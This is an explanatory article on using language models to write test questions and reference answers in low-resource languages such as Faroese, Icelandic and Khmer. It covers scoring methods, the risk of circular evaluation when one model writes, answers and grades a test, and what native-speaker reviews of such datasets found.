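# Using language models to write test questions and reference answers in low-resource languages, and the risk of circular evaluation

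## What does it mean for a language model to write a test in a low-resource language?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers compare models by scoring them on tests, also called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored answers. English has many benchmarks, but most languages have few or none, so researchers who want to know how well a model handles Faroese or Bemba have begun using models to write the tests too. A model-written test is a set of evaluation questions, usually with answers, that a language model has produced. Creating tests this way saves a lot of time and money, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of ability, because a model that wrote the questions, supplied the answers or marked the replies has influenced its own score.

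### Items and scores

A test is made up of items, each of which usually has a source text, a question about that text, and a reference answer, which is the stored answer that a reply has to agree with. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), an English set of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles, includes a typical item whose source text is a paragraph describing precipitation as condensed water vapour that falls under gravity. The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". In SQuAD, and in the many sets that copied its format, the reference answer is always a run of words copied from the source text.

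The strictest of the three common ways to score a reply is exact match. A program checks whether the reply matches the reference answer exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. If the reference answer is "gravity", the reply "Gravity." scores 1 and "The force of gravity" scores 0.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision *P*, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall *R*, the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the reply:

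$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two answers that people gave to the same question, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the shorter is the reference answer and the longer is the reply. Leaving out "the", two of the reply's four words match, so *P* is 0.5. Both reference words are present, so *R* is 1. F1 is therefore 0.67, where exact match would give 0. If an item has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the score for the whole test is the average over items. However, F1 measures shared words, not meaning. If the reference answer is "19 October 1512" and a model gives the wrong answer "19 October 1521", two of the three words match on each side and F1 is again 0.67.

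The remaining way is to use a judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then grades the reply under written instructions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which treats judging by model as standard practice, has an example of why people want one. If the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the reply is "the FBI", exact match and F1 both give 0 because the two share no words, while a judge that recognises the abbreviation gives full marks.

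The case for a judge looks even stronger outside English, because many languages change the form of a word according to its role in the sentence. If an Icelandic source text has the genitive *Reykjavíkur* ("of Reykjavík") and this becomes the reference answer, a model that replies with the plain form *Reykjavík* has the right city but scores 0 under both string measures. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, warn that such measures were developed around English and fit heavily inflected languages poorly. But they add that judges also tend to agree less well with people in low-resource languages, so using a judge introduces another problem.

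Whoever writes the reference answers also has a good deal of influence over the scores, because a judge's accuracy depends on those answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong replies too much credit, while judges that rely only on the reference answer repeat its gaps. Such gaps are common even in careful human work. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) describes a question about where the United States launches space shuttles from. The only stored answer was "florida", so a model that named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center got no credit.

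### Low-resource languages and their missing tests

A low-resource language has little digital text and few available annotators (people a project can pay to write or label data). The number of speakers is not part of the definition, so Quechua counts as low-resource even though it has millions.

Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 research papers, found definitions based on four different things: politics and money; the supply of speakers, experts and devices; existing data and software; and how much say a community has in what others build for it. A language can rank higher than another on one of these and lower on the next. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and official status in Greenland, and Cherokee has around 2,000 speakers, yet the language catalogue Ethnologue rates Cherokee's digital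 support higher. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes replacing the single label with five levels, from very low to very high, based on eleven separate dimensions, but no such scale has displaced the label.

Low-resource languages have few tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, and found that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second dataset. The ten best-supplied languages have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sorting short texts by sentiment.

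Cost explains part of this. For English questions and answers, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid online workers in the United States and Canada $9 an hour and suggested spending four minutes on each paragraph to write up to five questions with answers. At five questions per paragraph, each costs 12 cents. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, assume almost the same price, ten cents an example, when they estimate that multilingual benchmarks published from 2021 to 2024 cost more than $11 million. That price per example is rough and probably far too low for a small language, because it depends on having many online workers who speak the language and want the work.

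Without that marketplace, a project has to build its own team. *AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023) did this for ten African languages, with two to six paid native speakers for each. The teams wrote questions in their own language and translated them into English or French. They then marked answers in English or French Wikipedia paragraphs and translated those answers back. They worked through English and French because many of the languages have little good material online. Fon and Bemba had no Wikipedia at the time, so their question writers worked from prompts in French and English.

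Another obstacle, which money alone does not remove, is that test makers increasingly work in languages they do not speak, as Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues point out in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026). Since human work is slow and expensive, they often either machine-translate an existing English test or have a language model generate new items. Either way, a developer who cannot read the language cannot judge whether the result is good.

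### From crowdworkers to generators

Automatic question writing is older than language models. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) traces it back several decades in educational testing, where specialists wrote templates by hand and a program filled them in. Large crowdsourced question sets later gave researchers data to train on. *Neural Question Generation from Text* (2017) used SQuAD's human-written questions to train a neural network that turned sentences into questions without hand-made rules. Later models needed only an instruction, not this training. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) had language models write whole sets of test questions, partly because crowdwork was slow and expensive. Researchers then used the approach for smaller languages, including Faroese in *FoQA* (Simonsen, Nielsen and Einarsson,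 2025) and Icelandic in *WikiQA-IS* (Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues, 2025). On a much larger scale, *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a single model, Google's Gemini-1.5-pro, to write 1,220,757 items in 306 languages from Wikipedia articles. Smart aimed for 5,000 items per language but ran out of articles in 101 of them, including Cherokee, which ended up with 185 items despite its digital support.

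### Four roles and the meaning of circularity

Scoring a model on a test of this kind involves four tasks: writing the question, writing the reference answer, answering the question, and grading the answer. In a traditional test, people write the questions and reference answers, the tested model only answers, and a string comparison grades its answers. A language model can do any of the four tasks, and nothing technical prevents one model from doing all of them. The generator is the model that writes the questions or the reference answers.

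An evaluation is circular when the model being scored, or a close relative, influences the score by writing the questions, writing the reference answers or grading the replies. A close relative might be another version from the same developer, or a model trained on the other's output.

| Writes question | Writes reference answer | Answers | Grades | Where circularity enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
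| yes | | yes | | The model chose the topics and the wording. Whatever it cannot turn into a question never counts against it. |
| | yes | yes | | The model's mistakes become the standard, and it gains points by repeating them. |
| | | yes | yes | The model may mark its own replies too generously. |
| yes | yes | | yes | Nowhere, if the tested models are unrelated. But no second party checks a wrong reference answer. |
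| yes | yes | yes | yes | At every step, with no outside check on any of them. |

The Faroe Islands held a referendum on independence in 1946 and received home rule in 1948. Suppose a model writing a test confuses the two and produces the question "In what year did the Faroe Islands gain home rule?" with the reference answer "1946". If the same model later takes the test and repeats the mistake, it gets the point, while a model that answers "1948" loses it. A human typing error in the year would have taken the point from every well-informed model, so the ranking would hardly have changed. The generator's error favours the generator because it is correlated with the generator's own answers. Neither exact-match scoring nor a judge that follows the reference answer can detect this, but a Faroese reader who knows the date could.

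Self-bias is a model's undeserved advantage on a test that it wrote, graded or both. These are different situations, so it is always worth specifying which one is meant. Self-preference is a narrower term for a judge's tendency to grade its own answers higher than they deserve. Circularity is the arrangement that makes such advantages possible, but a circular test may favour no model. Experiments are needed to find out whether an advantage exists and how large it is.

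Language models commonly fill more than one role in the same evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo wrote the Faroese questions and answers and was also among the models that Simonsen and colleagues tested on them. It wrote the Icelandic items as well, and a related model, GPT-4o, graded the replies, including its own. In both projects, native speakers reviewed items before they entered the main test set, which reduces the circularity because reviewers can remove or correct the generator's mistakes.

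### Closed-book questions and reading comprehension

How much harm a generator can do depends on what the tested model is given. In reading comprehension, the answer is in a text that comes with the question. In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and must have learned the answer beforehand. Roberts and colleagues, who named this task, compare it to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material. The same question can serve for either task. For example, "What causes precipitation to fall?" tests reading comprehension if the paragraph is attached, and knowledge of physics otherwise.

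Reading comprehension constrains the generator more. If the reference answer must appear word for word in the source text, a programmer who doesn't know the language can check that it does with a few lines of code. The generator can still pick the wrong words from the text or ask an ungrammatical question, but a more common risk is that the question is too easy. Ogundepo and colleagues note that people who see the answer passage before they write a question tend to reuse its wording, and a generator that works from an article is always given the passage first. The tested model can then find the answer by matching words, with little grasp of the language.

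A closed-book question has to stand on its own, so a missing detail can more easily spoil it. Roberts and colleagues examined a question about who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The stored answer is Karen Bradley, and the model answered James Brokenshire. Both have held the post, and the question gives no date. The bigger worry is that a generator writing from memory turns its own errors into reference answers. The usual protection is grounding, which means giving the generator a source document that must support both the question and the answer. The tester need not show that document to the tested model. Arnardóttir and colleagues had their generator write from Icelandic articles, then gave the tested models the questions without the articles.

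Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or their source material in a tested model's training data, also affects the two formats differently. It is clearly a problem for reading comprehension, since a model that has memorised the article can answer without reading it. For closed-book questions, it is harder to say which exposure is a problem. *NanoKnow* (2026) attributes the better closed-book scores of larger models to their having memorised more of their training data. On that view, the test is meant to measure some exposure to the facts, but not whether the model has seen the question together with its stored answer.

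A low closed-book score in a small language is also hard to interpret. A model that fails a question in Faroese may lack the fact, or it may have learned the fact from Danish or English text and be unable to produce it in Faroese. Asking the same question in Danish would help distinguish the two cases.

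## How is a model told to write questions and answers in one language?

To generate a test item, a program simply inserts a source document into a prompt (the written instruction a language model receives), sends the prompt to the model and stores the reply. The remaining choices are how to word the prompt and what to do with the replies. The Faroese set FoQA and the Icelandic set WikiQA-IS were both generated with GPT-4-turbo in small, closely related languages, but they differ on almost every choice, starting with the language of the prompt.

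### The Faroese pipeline

Simonsen and colleagues used the 1,675 Faroese Wikipedia articles longer than 1,000 characters and wrote their instructions to the model in English. Each request began with a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role. It described the model as a generator of Faroese question-answering data and added, "The only language you know is Faroese." This can't be literally true of a model that follows English instructions, so the aim was presumably to keep words from other languages out of the output.

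The article came next, followed by these rules:

- Write 2 to 10 questions, depending on the length of the article, all of which the article answers.
- Copy each answer exactly as it appears in the article, including capitals.
- Keep answers as short as possible, without the surrounding sentence.
- Give every question a different answer.
- Write all questions and answers in Faroese.
- Return the result in JSON, a fixed format that a program can read.

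Most of these rules help with scoring, since exact match and word-overlap F1 work well with short, copied answers. Requiring different answers stops the model from asking for the same fact twice in different words, but only within a single article. The program discarded any reply that broke the format.

The generated questions followed the wording of the articles too closely. Simonsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented English sentence, "Jane Smith is an executive and her bike is red." A generator tends to turn this into "What colour is Jane Smith's bike?", which a program could answer by matching words. They wanted questions more like "What colour is the executive's bicycle?", where the reader has to recognise a synonym and connect two facts about the same person. So they sent each question to GPT-4-turbo again, asking it to keep the meaning but use synonyms or a different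 valid word order.

However, the prompt for this second call includes the question but not the article. The model can still change "bike" to "bicycle", but it can't know that Jane Smith is an executive unless she is well known. The call also makes the model write each question in Faroese a second time, which gives it another chance to make grammatical mistakes. Simonsen and colleagues did not measure whether the reworded questions were harder than the originals, and they leave testing a Faroese prompt and other variants to future work. The process produced 10,001 items, and the native speaker who checked part of them marked more than half of those as faulty.

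### The Icelandic pipeline

Arnardóttir and colleagues wrote their whole prompt in Icelandic, including a system prompt that translates as "You are a meticulous assistant". They used it to ask for one question from each of 41,569 Icelandic Wikipedia articles of at least 250 characters and 6,672 news articles from the broadcaster RÚV.

Most of the rules follow from the closed-book format. The question should be general and concern the content of the document. It must not mention the document, because "according to the article" means nothing to a reader who doesn't have the article. If time matters, the question and answer must both state the date or year and must not refer to anything "current". Such a rule would have excluded the undated question about the secretary of state for Northern Ireland that Roberts and colleagues examined.

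The answer had to be concise, but the generator could phrase it freely instead of copying it from the article. This lets the generator put a name into the grammatical form that the question calls for, which matters in Icelandic. However, a program can no longer check the answer against the article. Free phrasing also allows grammatical errors in the reference answers, and GPT-4-turbo often got Icelandic noun endings wrong. Arnardóttir and colleagues therefore ran all the questions and answers through a separate model trained to correct Icelandic spelling and grammar, which changed 26% of the questions and 42% of the answers. The Faroese team could not have corrected its answers this way without breaking the exact match with the article.

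The Icelandic prompt also instructs the model to return an empty question and answer if a document is short, of poor quality, or unrelated to Icelandic culture or history. FoQA's prompt has no such option and requires at least two questions from every article, however little it contains.

The team revised these instructions over several rounds until the output was reliably good. That is a sensible way to write a prompt, but it doesn't show which rules improved the output.

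### The generator as its own filter

The same Icelandic prompt also tells the generator to give two scores from 0 to 1. One covers how good and general its question is and how closely the question relates to Icelandic culture or history. The other rates the document in a similar way. Arnardóttir and colleagues kept an item only if both scores reached 0.7, a threshold they chose "based on intuition" after looking at documents and questions. About 29% of the Wikipedia questions and 20% of the news questions passed, some 13,400 in all. These low pass rates are weak evidence about the quality of the writing, because a good question unrelated to Iceland, such as one about Danish football, would also fail.

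This filter is circular because the model that wrote the question also decides whether it is good enough. If the generator misreads a passage from a saga and takes the killer for the victim, it writes a question with the wrong name as the reference answer. When it then scores the item, it relies on the same misreading and has already given the wrong name earlier in the same reply, so the item may well get a high score. Neither score measures whether the answer is correct, so even an honest and capable scorer could let the mistake through.

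The filter also affects which topics remain, because it favours articles that the generator classifies as Icelandic culture and questions that it rates as good. If the generator or a closely related model is later evaluated on the test, the generator will have both written and selected the questions. A simple check would be to have a native speaker read a sample of the discarded items and look for good questions among them.

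Other projects use similar filters. *In2x at WMT25 Translation Task* (2025) describes how a model writes instructions to train a translation system, then checks them for correctness, cultural fit and native style. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) build tests in English and Italian automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the items and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores them, and an item needs 8 out of 10 to pass. Using a second model is an improvement, but both models come from Google, and Sordo and colleagues acknowledge that a model from another family could be less biased.

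There is some evidence that self-filtering works. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) had four open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families write example sentences in 11 languages. They trained a small classifier on these sentences and measured how well it sorted real sentences by topic, sentiment or the speaker's intent. When the prompt contained examples in the language, letting the generator discard its own bad sentences raised the average score on all three tasks, by 1.5 to 2.9 points out of 100. But they could measure this gain only because they had human-labelled data to test the classifier on. When the filtered output is itself the test, the effect of filtering can't be measured unless someone supplies an outside measure.

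A filter can instead be based on a native speaker's knowledge. In *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, Loem, Imajo and colleagues (2026) used models to write only the reference answers. A native speaker wrote 50 questions in Khmer, the official language of Cambodia, and an example answer to each. The team derived keyword rules from those examples, and a program dropped generated answers that lacked the required keywords. This filter doesn't rely on the model to judge its own answers, but it still lets many invalid ones through. When one of the team hand-checked samples of the answers that had passed, 52% of those from Gemma-4-31B were valid, meaning correct, complete and properly spelled, compared with 8% of those from the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B.

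### Language, register and length

Most instructions in these prompts follow convention, and few researchers have compared them with alternatives. The best-studied instructions concern language, but the experiments mostly measured training data rather than test questions.

Even a simple instruction to write in a named language can fail. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, used one prompt for all three languages to make training data with GPT-4o-mini. In a sample of 100 Bavarian items, 70% of the questions but only 6% of the answers were in Standard German. The researchers suspect that questions are rarer than statements in the model's training text, and that dialect questions are rarer still. If so, models used to generate tests may be weakest at writing the questions. Bavarian is an extreme case, though, because it has no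 standard spelling and is very close to Standard German, which the model writes well.

The source document can also override the instruction. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025), a paper on generating training text in Indian languages, describes a case where the source was a news article that mentioned the government of Telangana, a Telugu-speaking state. The prompt asked for Gujarati, but the model wrote in Telugu.

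Manoj and colleagues also compared prompt languages directly. They took documents that exist in both English and an Indian language, varied the language of the document and of the instructions, and measured how much of the output their automatic filters discarded.

| Output language | Indian-language document and instructions | Indian-language document, English instructions | English document and instructions |
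|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 24.15% | 15.85% | 17.45% |
| Tamil | 5.30% | 3.00% | 3.83% |
| Telugu | 4.73% | 3.03% | 3.10% |
| Malayalam | 11.40% | 9.70% | 11.50% |
| Hindi | 1.13% | 0.60% | 1.03% |
| Punjabi | 4.97% | 5.03% | 7.97% |
| Marathi | 0.93% | 1.05% | 1.20% |
| Bengali | 0.33% | 0.47% | 0.57% |

With an Indian-language document, English instructions did better in five of the eight languages, and by a wide margin in Gujarati. In the other three, instructions in the language itself did better by less than 0.15 percentage points. The language of the document had a more consistent effect, with documents in the output language doing better than their English counterparts in every case. This gives some indirect support to FoQA's combination of English instructions and Faroese articles. The support is weak because the filters check for problems such as the wrong language, repetition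 and unlikely word sequences, and would miss much of what a native reader finds unnatural.

Giving the model examples in the target language seems to help more than the choice of prompt language. With self-filtering in both cases, Anikina and colleagues found that replacing ten English examples with ten in the target language raised the average score by 5.7 points for sentiment and 2.0 for intent, though the intent gain in Swahili was more than 7 points. The gain for topics was only 0.4, possibly because the topic data had originally been translated from English. *Cross-lingual Transfer for Automatic Question Generation by Learning Interrogative Structures* (2024) similarly reports that a model wrote much better questions when it was shown how the target language forms them. Asking a native speaker for ten sentences per category is a modest request, but the prompts of FoQA and WikiQA-IS contain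 no examples. *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples* (2025) describes using English question-answer pairs, or five pairs from a mixture of other languages, when no examples exist in the target language.

A prompt cannot give a model an ability it lacks. *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (2026) reports that a model given examples still mixed in words from other languages and wrote ungrammatical sentences, and that these problems were worse in languages with fewer resources. Loem and colleagues measured a similar gap by running the same two models in Japanese and Khmer, with eight worked examples in each prompt. For Gemma-4-31B, the share of all generated answers that both passed the rules and were valid was 68% in Japanese and 30% in Khmer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 38% in Japanese and 2% in Khmer, so getting 40 valid answers to one Khmer question would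 take about 2,000 attempts. The questions differed between the two languages, which may explain part of the gap, and both models are much smaller than the best ones of late 2026.

Nearly all rules on register and length follow custom. Loem and colleagues ask for reference answers of two or three sentences. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) specifies sentences of 5 to 15 words that suit the place where people speak the language. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for producing training data, adds guidelines specific to each language, which a team cannot reuse for another.

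*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate style instructions. Its meta-prompt is a template with blanks for the language, topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, writer, writing proficiency and length, which a program fills at random for each item. There are 18 styles, from academic to rushed, and 12 kinds of writer, including children and experts. The result might be a request for a short, humorous question on food safety from a teenager who writes badly. The template is in English, even for the French, Chinese and Korean tests, and ends with a reminder to write in the requested language. For translation tests, a similar template says in capital letters that the reference translation must sound natural. A native speaker has to judge whether the model meets this requirement in a particular language.

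### One answer and no opinion

In a test with stored answers, a question is objective in practice if two well-informed readers would accept the same answer. FoQA and WikiQA-IS try to achieve this by requesting short answers drawn from a document, and WikiQA-IS adds its rule on dates. Neither prompt includes an instruction to use neutral wording or avoid disputed matters. Using an encyclopedia article as the source offers some protection, but a question can still assume an opinion. For example, only someone who agrees that a reform failed can answer "Why did the reform fail?"

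Sordo and colleagues' prompt for repairing weak answers explicitly tells the model to present balanced perspectives on controversial topics. The rule applies only at this late stage and only to the answer, so a loaded question stays as it is. It is also hard to follow alongside another of their rules, which limits the answer to one short sentence or a few factual words. A balanced account of a dispute rarely fits in that space, and it is hard to mark replies against. It would be safer to leave questions on controversial topics out of the test.

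Other parts of the STELLAR-E prompts make it less likely that a question has a single correct answer. The generator receives no source document and has to write questions that a machine learning model cannot answer or will get wrong. A further step makes the questions harder, and it may do so by introducing ambiguity. The same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the reference answers. If the questions are as hard for a model as the prompt requires, many of those answers should be wrong.

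It probably succeeded only in part. Before the extra steps to make the test harder and more varied, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.43 out of 10 on the generated English questions, well above its 8.17 on Mintaka, an existing set that Sordo and colleagues used as their human-made standard. The simplest explanation is that the generated questions were easy. But the generator, the tested model and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, all came from one family, and the judge compared replies with the stored answers. Any mistakes the models share would also have pushed the score up.

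Pombal and colleagues want open-ended questions that allow varied replies instead of a single answer, and about a fifth of their general test has the difficulty label "arguably impossible to answer". A judge grades each reply from 1 to 6 without needing a reference answer. In an English experiment, adding a reference answer only slightly increased how often the test put two models in the same order as human voters did. That result comes from a strong judge working in English, so it offers little reassurance for a language in which the judge may not notice a false statement.

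None of these projects compared prompts with and without a neutrality rule. The rules on dates and on not mentioning the document are also untested, but their logic is hard to fault, and a reviewer can see immediately when a question breaks them.

### Repetition

A model that receives each request separately has no record of the questions it wrote before, so an instruction not to repeat questions can work only within a single request, unless the prompt includes the earlier ones. Grounding each request in a different article avoids much of the repetition, since a new article usually leads to new questions. Without articles, a team needs another way to vary its requests.

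A model asked for many items at once has the earlier ones in its context as it writes the rest. Winkler and colleagues asked for 50 pairs per call and removed duplicates until they had 1,500. Without duplicates, this would have taken 30 calls. English took 46, German 34 and Bavarian 33. In a dialect without standard spelling, the same question can appear in two spellings, and a simple search for duplicates may count it as two. The lower number of calls therefore does not show that the model wrote more varied questions in Bavarian.

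Sordo and colleagues combine large batches with lists of topics. A person first writes a set of question types, eight in their experiment, and a model lists twenty topics of up to three words for each type. In each call, they then give the model five random topics and ask for 50 items, telling it to avoid repeating words and to mix questions with commands. Fifty calls produce roughly 2,500 items. They limited batches to 50 items because larger ones often became repetitive.

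After that, they remove near-duplicates. An embedding model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a program drops any item that lies too close to another. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 9.43 to 9.14 in English and from 8.91 to 8.86 in Italian, which suggests that the repeated items were a little easier. Rewriting the questions to be harder lowered the scores further, to 8.74 and 8.58. If the embedding model represents a low-resource language poorly, this filter may drop questions that are actually different or miss real duplicates.

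Removing duplicate questions does not prevent the rest from all being of one type. *SynDARin* (2024) put ten examples in its prompt, then deleted repeated questions and any whose answer did not appear word for word in the text. Of the 2,992 English questions it counts by type, 1,536 were "what" questions and only 16 were "why" questions. The word-for-word rule, which FoQA also uses, may partly explain this, since a reason is harder to copy from a text as a short phrase than a name or a date.

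Pombal and colleagues provide the best evidence that instructions can create useful variety. The blanks in their template allow more than 9.8 million combinations. When they filled in more of the blanks, the English test's agreement with human voters on which of two models is better rose by more than 6 percentage points. Increasing the test from 100 to 500 questions added only about 2.5 points. This is encouraging for small languages, because a native speaker can realistically check 100 questions. The topic list would need replacing, however. Pombal and colleagues used the same one for every language, and it includes Berlin's nightlife and luxury living in Dubai, so a test built from it would poorly represent what Faroese or Khmer speakers ask.

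Using several generators also adds variety. Loem and colleagues measured what share of the three-unit character sequences in one model's Khmer answers also appeared in a set of 40 reference answers by other models. With the same prompt, the average was 59% when all 40 came from one model family and 74% when they came from eight.

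## What do native speakers find when they check the questions?

Native speakers who read model-written questions in small languages reject or rewrite a large share of them. Reviewers checked the Faroese set FoQA and the Icelandic set WikiQA-IS item by item, and fewer than half of the items they read in each set were usable without editing. Some faults, such as a missing preposition, don't affect the score, but others make the question unanswerable.

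### Faults in the Faroese questions

A native speaker checked 4,130 of FoQA's 10,001 items for Simonsen and colleagues, following guidelines with three tiers. The first tier was grammar, including agreement, case, word order and spelling. An error in the question made the whole item "incorrect", while an error only in the answer made it an "incorrect answer". The second tier was meaning. The annotator also labelled an item "incorrect answer" if its answer didn't address the question or didn't fit the article. Items that passed both checks were "correct". The annotator repaired some of the faulty questions but none of the answers, because an edited answer might no longer match the article word for word.

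Of the 4,130 items, 1,759 (43%) were correct, 1,908 (46%) had a bad question, 222 (5%) had a bad answer, and 241 (6%) had a question that the annotator corrected. The annotator corrected only a selection of questions, partly so that the team could test whether GPT-4-turbo favours its own wording, so the last number does not measure how many were worth repairing. The team probably stopped at a round total, since the correct and corrected items add up to exactly 2,000.

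The number of bad answers is also a little misleading, because the native speakers checked grammar first and counted an item with both an ungrammatical question and a wrong answer only as a bad question. Among the 1,981 items whose question passed, 222 (about 11%) had a bad answer. That is still fairly low, probably because the generator had to copy its answers from an existing article and so had little chance to make grammatical mistakes.

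Most of the errors in the questions were grammatical, according to the annotator, who described several common types:

- Wrong gender. A question about the length of a swimming pool used a neuter form where Faroese needs a masculine one.
- Missing prepositions. "Hvørjum ári doyði Stephen Hawking?" asks which year Hawking died but leaves out *í* ("in").
- Icelandic words. A question about the speed of the Earth used the Icelandic *hraði* ("speed") with a Faroese ending.
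- Wrong terms. The generator consistently called a capital city *høvuðsbýur* ("main city") instead of *høvuðsstaður*.
- Spelling, punctuation and capitals. "Hvat ger Smyril?" was meant to ask what a merlin, a small falcon, does. With a capital letter, Smyril is a ferry.

These errors could have very different effects on a score. Any model that understands Faroese can tell what the Hawking question means, so the missing preposition probably doesn't lower any model's score, but the capital letter in "Smyril" changes what the question is about. FoQA's guidelines exclude both items, which is sensible for a test meant to represent Faroese, so 46% is not the share of questions that would have given a wrong score.

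The team then rechecked the 1,759 items marked correct and found errors in 41, or 2.3%. This rate is low, but the original annotator did half of the rechecking, so a second person saw only the other half. Nobody rechecked the rejected items, so an annotator who was too strict would have gone unnoticed.

### Items kept and items correct as generated

The Icelandic results look much better, but the reviewer edited most of the items that were kept. For Arnardóttir and colleagues, a native speaker with a degree in linguistics read WikiQA-IS items alongside their source articles and kept 1,900 of the 2,116 items from Wikipedia, or 90%. The team takes this as a sign that its generation process works well. The reviewer was allowed to rewrite items to save them. Some edits fixed a spelling mistake, while others revised the question and answer using the article. The automatic correction tool had also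 changed many of the questions and answers before the review.

The share of items kept therefore depends on how much editing the reviewer is willing to do, so the share correct as generated is a better measure of how well the model writes. Arnardóttir and colleagues report only the share kept, but their numbers give an upper limit on the share correct as generated. The reviewer read 2,390 items from both sources and kept 2,000, most of them with edits, so fewer than 1,000 can have been kept unchanged.

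| | FoQA (Faroese) | WikiQA-IS (Icelandic) |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 4,130 | 2,390 |
| Kept, with or without edits | 2,000 (48%) | 2,000 (84%) |
| Kept without a human edit | 1,759 (43%) | fewer than 1,000 (under 42%) |

On the stricter measure, the large Icelandic lead disappears. The comparison is still rough because the two reviews had different rules. The Icelandic items had already passed the generator's own filter and the correction tool, which gave them an advantage. But they also faced a more demanding reviewer, who required each item to sound natural, have a single unambiguous answer with no extra information, and relate to Icelandic culture or history.

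That last requirement seems to explain the poor result for news articles, where the reviewer kept only 100 of 274 items. Arnardóttir and colleagues attribute the difference to Wikipedia having a higher proportion of articles on Icelandic culture and history than contemporary news does. If they are right, the generator's filter worked badly on news, because all 274 items had passed it even though its scores were meant largely to measure a connection to Icelandic culture.

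Native speakers sometimes edit items that were already usable. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports that native-speaker reviewers of translated tests edited 60% of the Nepali items but judged 96% of them valid. The share edited ranged from 35% in Odia to 82% in Punjabi and did not track validity, which was lowest in Tamil, at 47%. Reporting only the edit rate or only the validity rate leaves out a good deal, and a project could easily record how many items reviewers accepted untouched, edited, and threw away.

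### Two checks of the same Icelandic questions

MultiWikiQA, the set that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in 306 languages, is too large to correct by hand. Two groups checked samples of it and reached quite different conclusions.

Smart recruited people through social media for a survey on how natural the questions sounded. Each survey contained 50 random questions in one language, which respondents rated from one to three stars, with instructions to ignore whether a question could be answered. The 156 respondents covered 30 languages, all of which averaged above two stars, including Faroese, Udmurt and others with fewer than a million native speakers. Smart concluded that the questions are of good quality and was "quite confident" that this holds for the other languages too.

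However, a language could average two stars with a mistake in every question, because two stars was the rating for a question that sounds mostly natural but has a part that looks wrong. Icelandic averaged about 2.68 over 150 ratings, which would be three people rating 50 questions each. So between 16% and 32% of its ratings must have been below three stars, depending on the mix of one-star and two-star ratings.

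Ingimundarson and colleagues checked the Icelandic part of MultiWikiQA as one of twelve test sets in their 2026 audit, and they looked at the answers as well as the questions. Three of them, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled a random sample of 250 of the 5,004 items. They used three labels:

- OK, for a valid item.
- F, for a flawed item with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
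- IC, for an item that is incorrect or severely flawed, for example because the answer is wrong.

The three linguists judged fewer than half of the sampled items OK. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, the third highest of the twelve sets. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

One of the bad items comes from an article about the Icelandic philosopher Salvör Nordal. The question asks which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal, and the reference answer is Salvör's parents. The article mentions no Sigurjón, and the only Icelander ever named Sigurjón Nordal has nothing to do with it. The question is fluent enough that it could have received three stars in Smart's survey. Yet it would reward a model for copying the parents' names from the article despite the strange name, and give no credit for the correct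 reply that the article mentions no such son.

Wrong facts probably explain only part of the gap between the two checks. Trained linguists may also notice grammatical errors that volunteers on social media let pass, and F covers small slips that a volunteer may not have thought worth a star. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that the audit's labels do not separate factual errors from linguistic ones, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The audit is the better guide to whether the items work as a test, because a question with a wrong reference answer is a bad test item even if it sounds natural.

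WikiQA-IS did much better in the same audit, although the linguists still found some invalid items in their sample of 200. A person had corrected the set, which probably explains much of the difference, but the two sets also differ in generator, prompt and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Agreement was also lower on WikiQA-IS, at 0.54. Human authorship doesn't guarantee a valid test either. In *Natural Questions in Icelandic*, an older set with questions written by people, the linguists found a question about the capital of Bolivia attached to a text about Kim Jong-Un. The people who made that set intended it for research on finding documents rather than comparing models.

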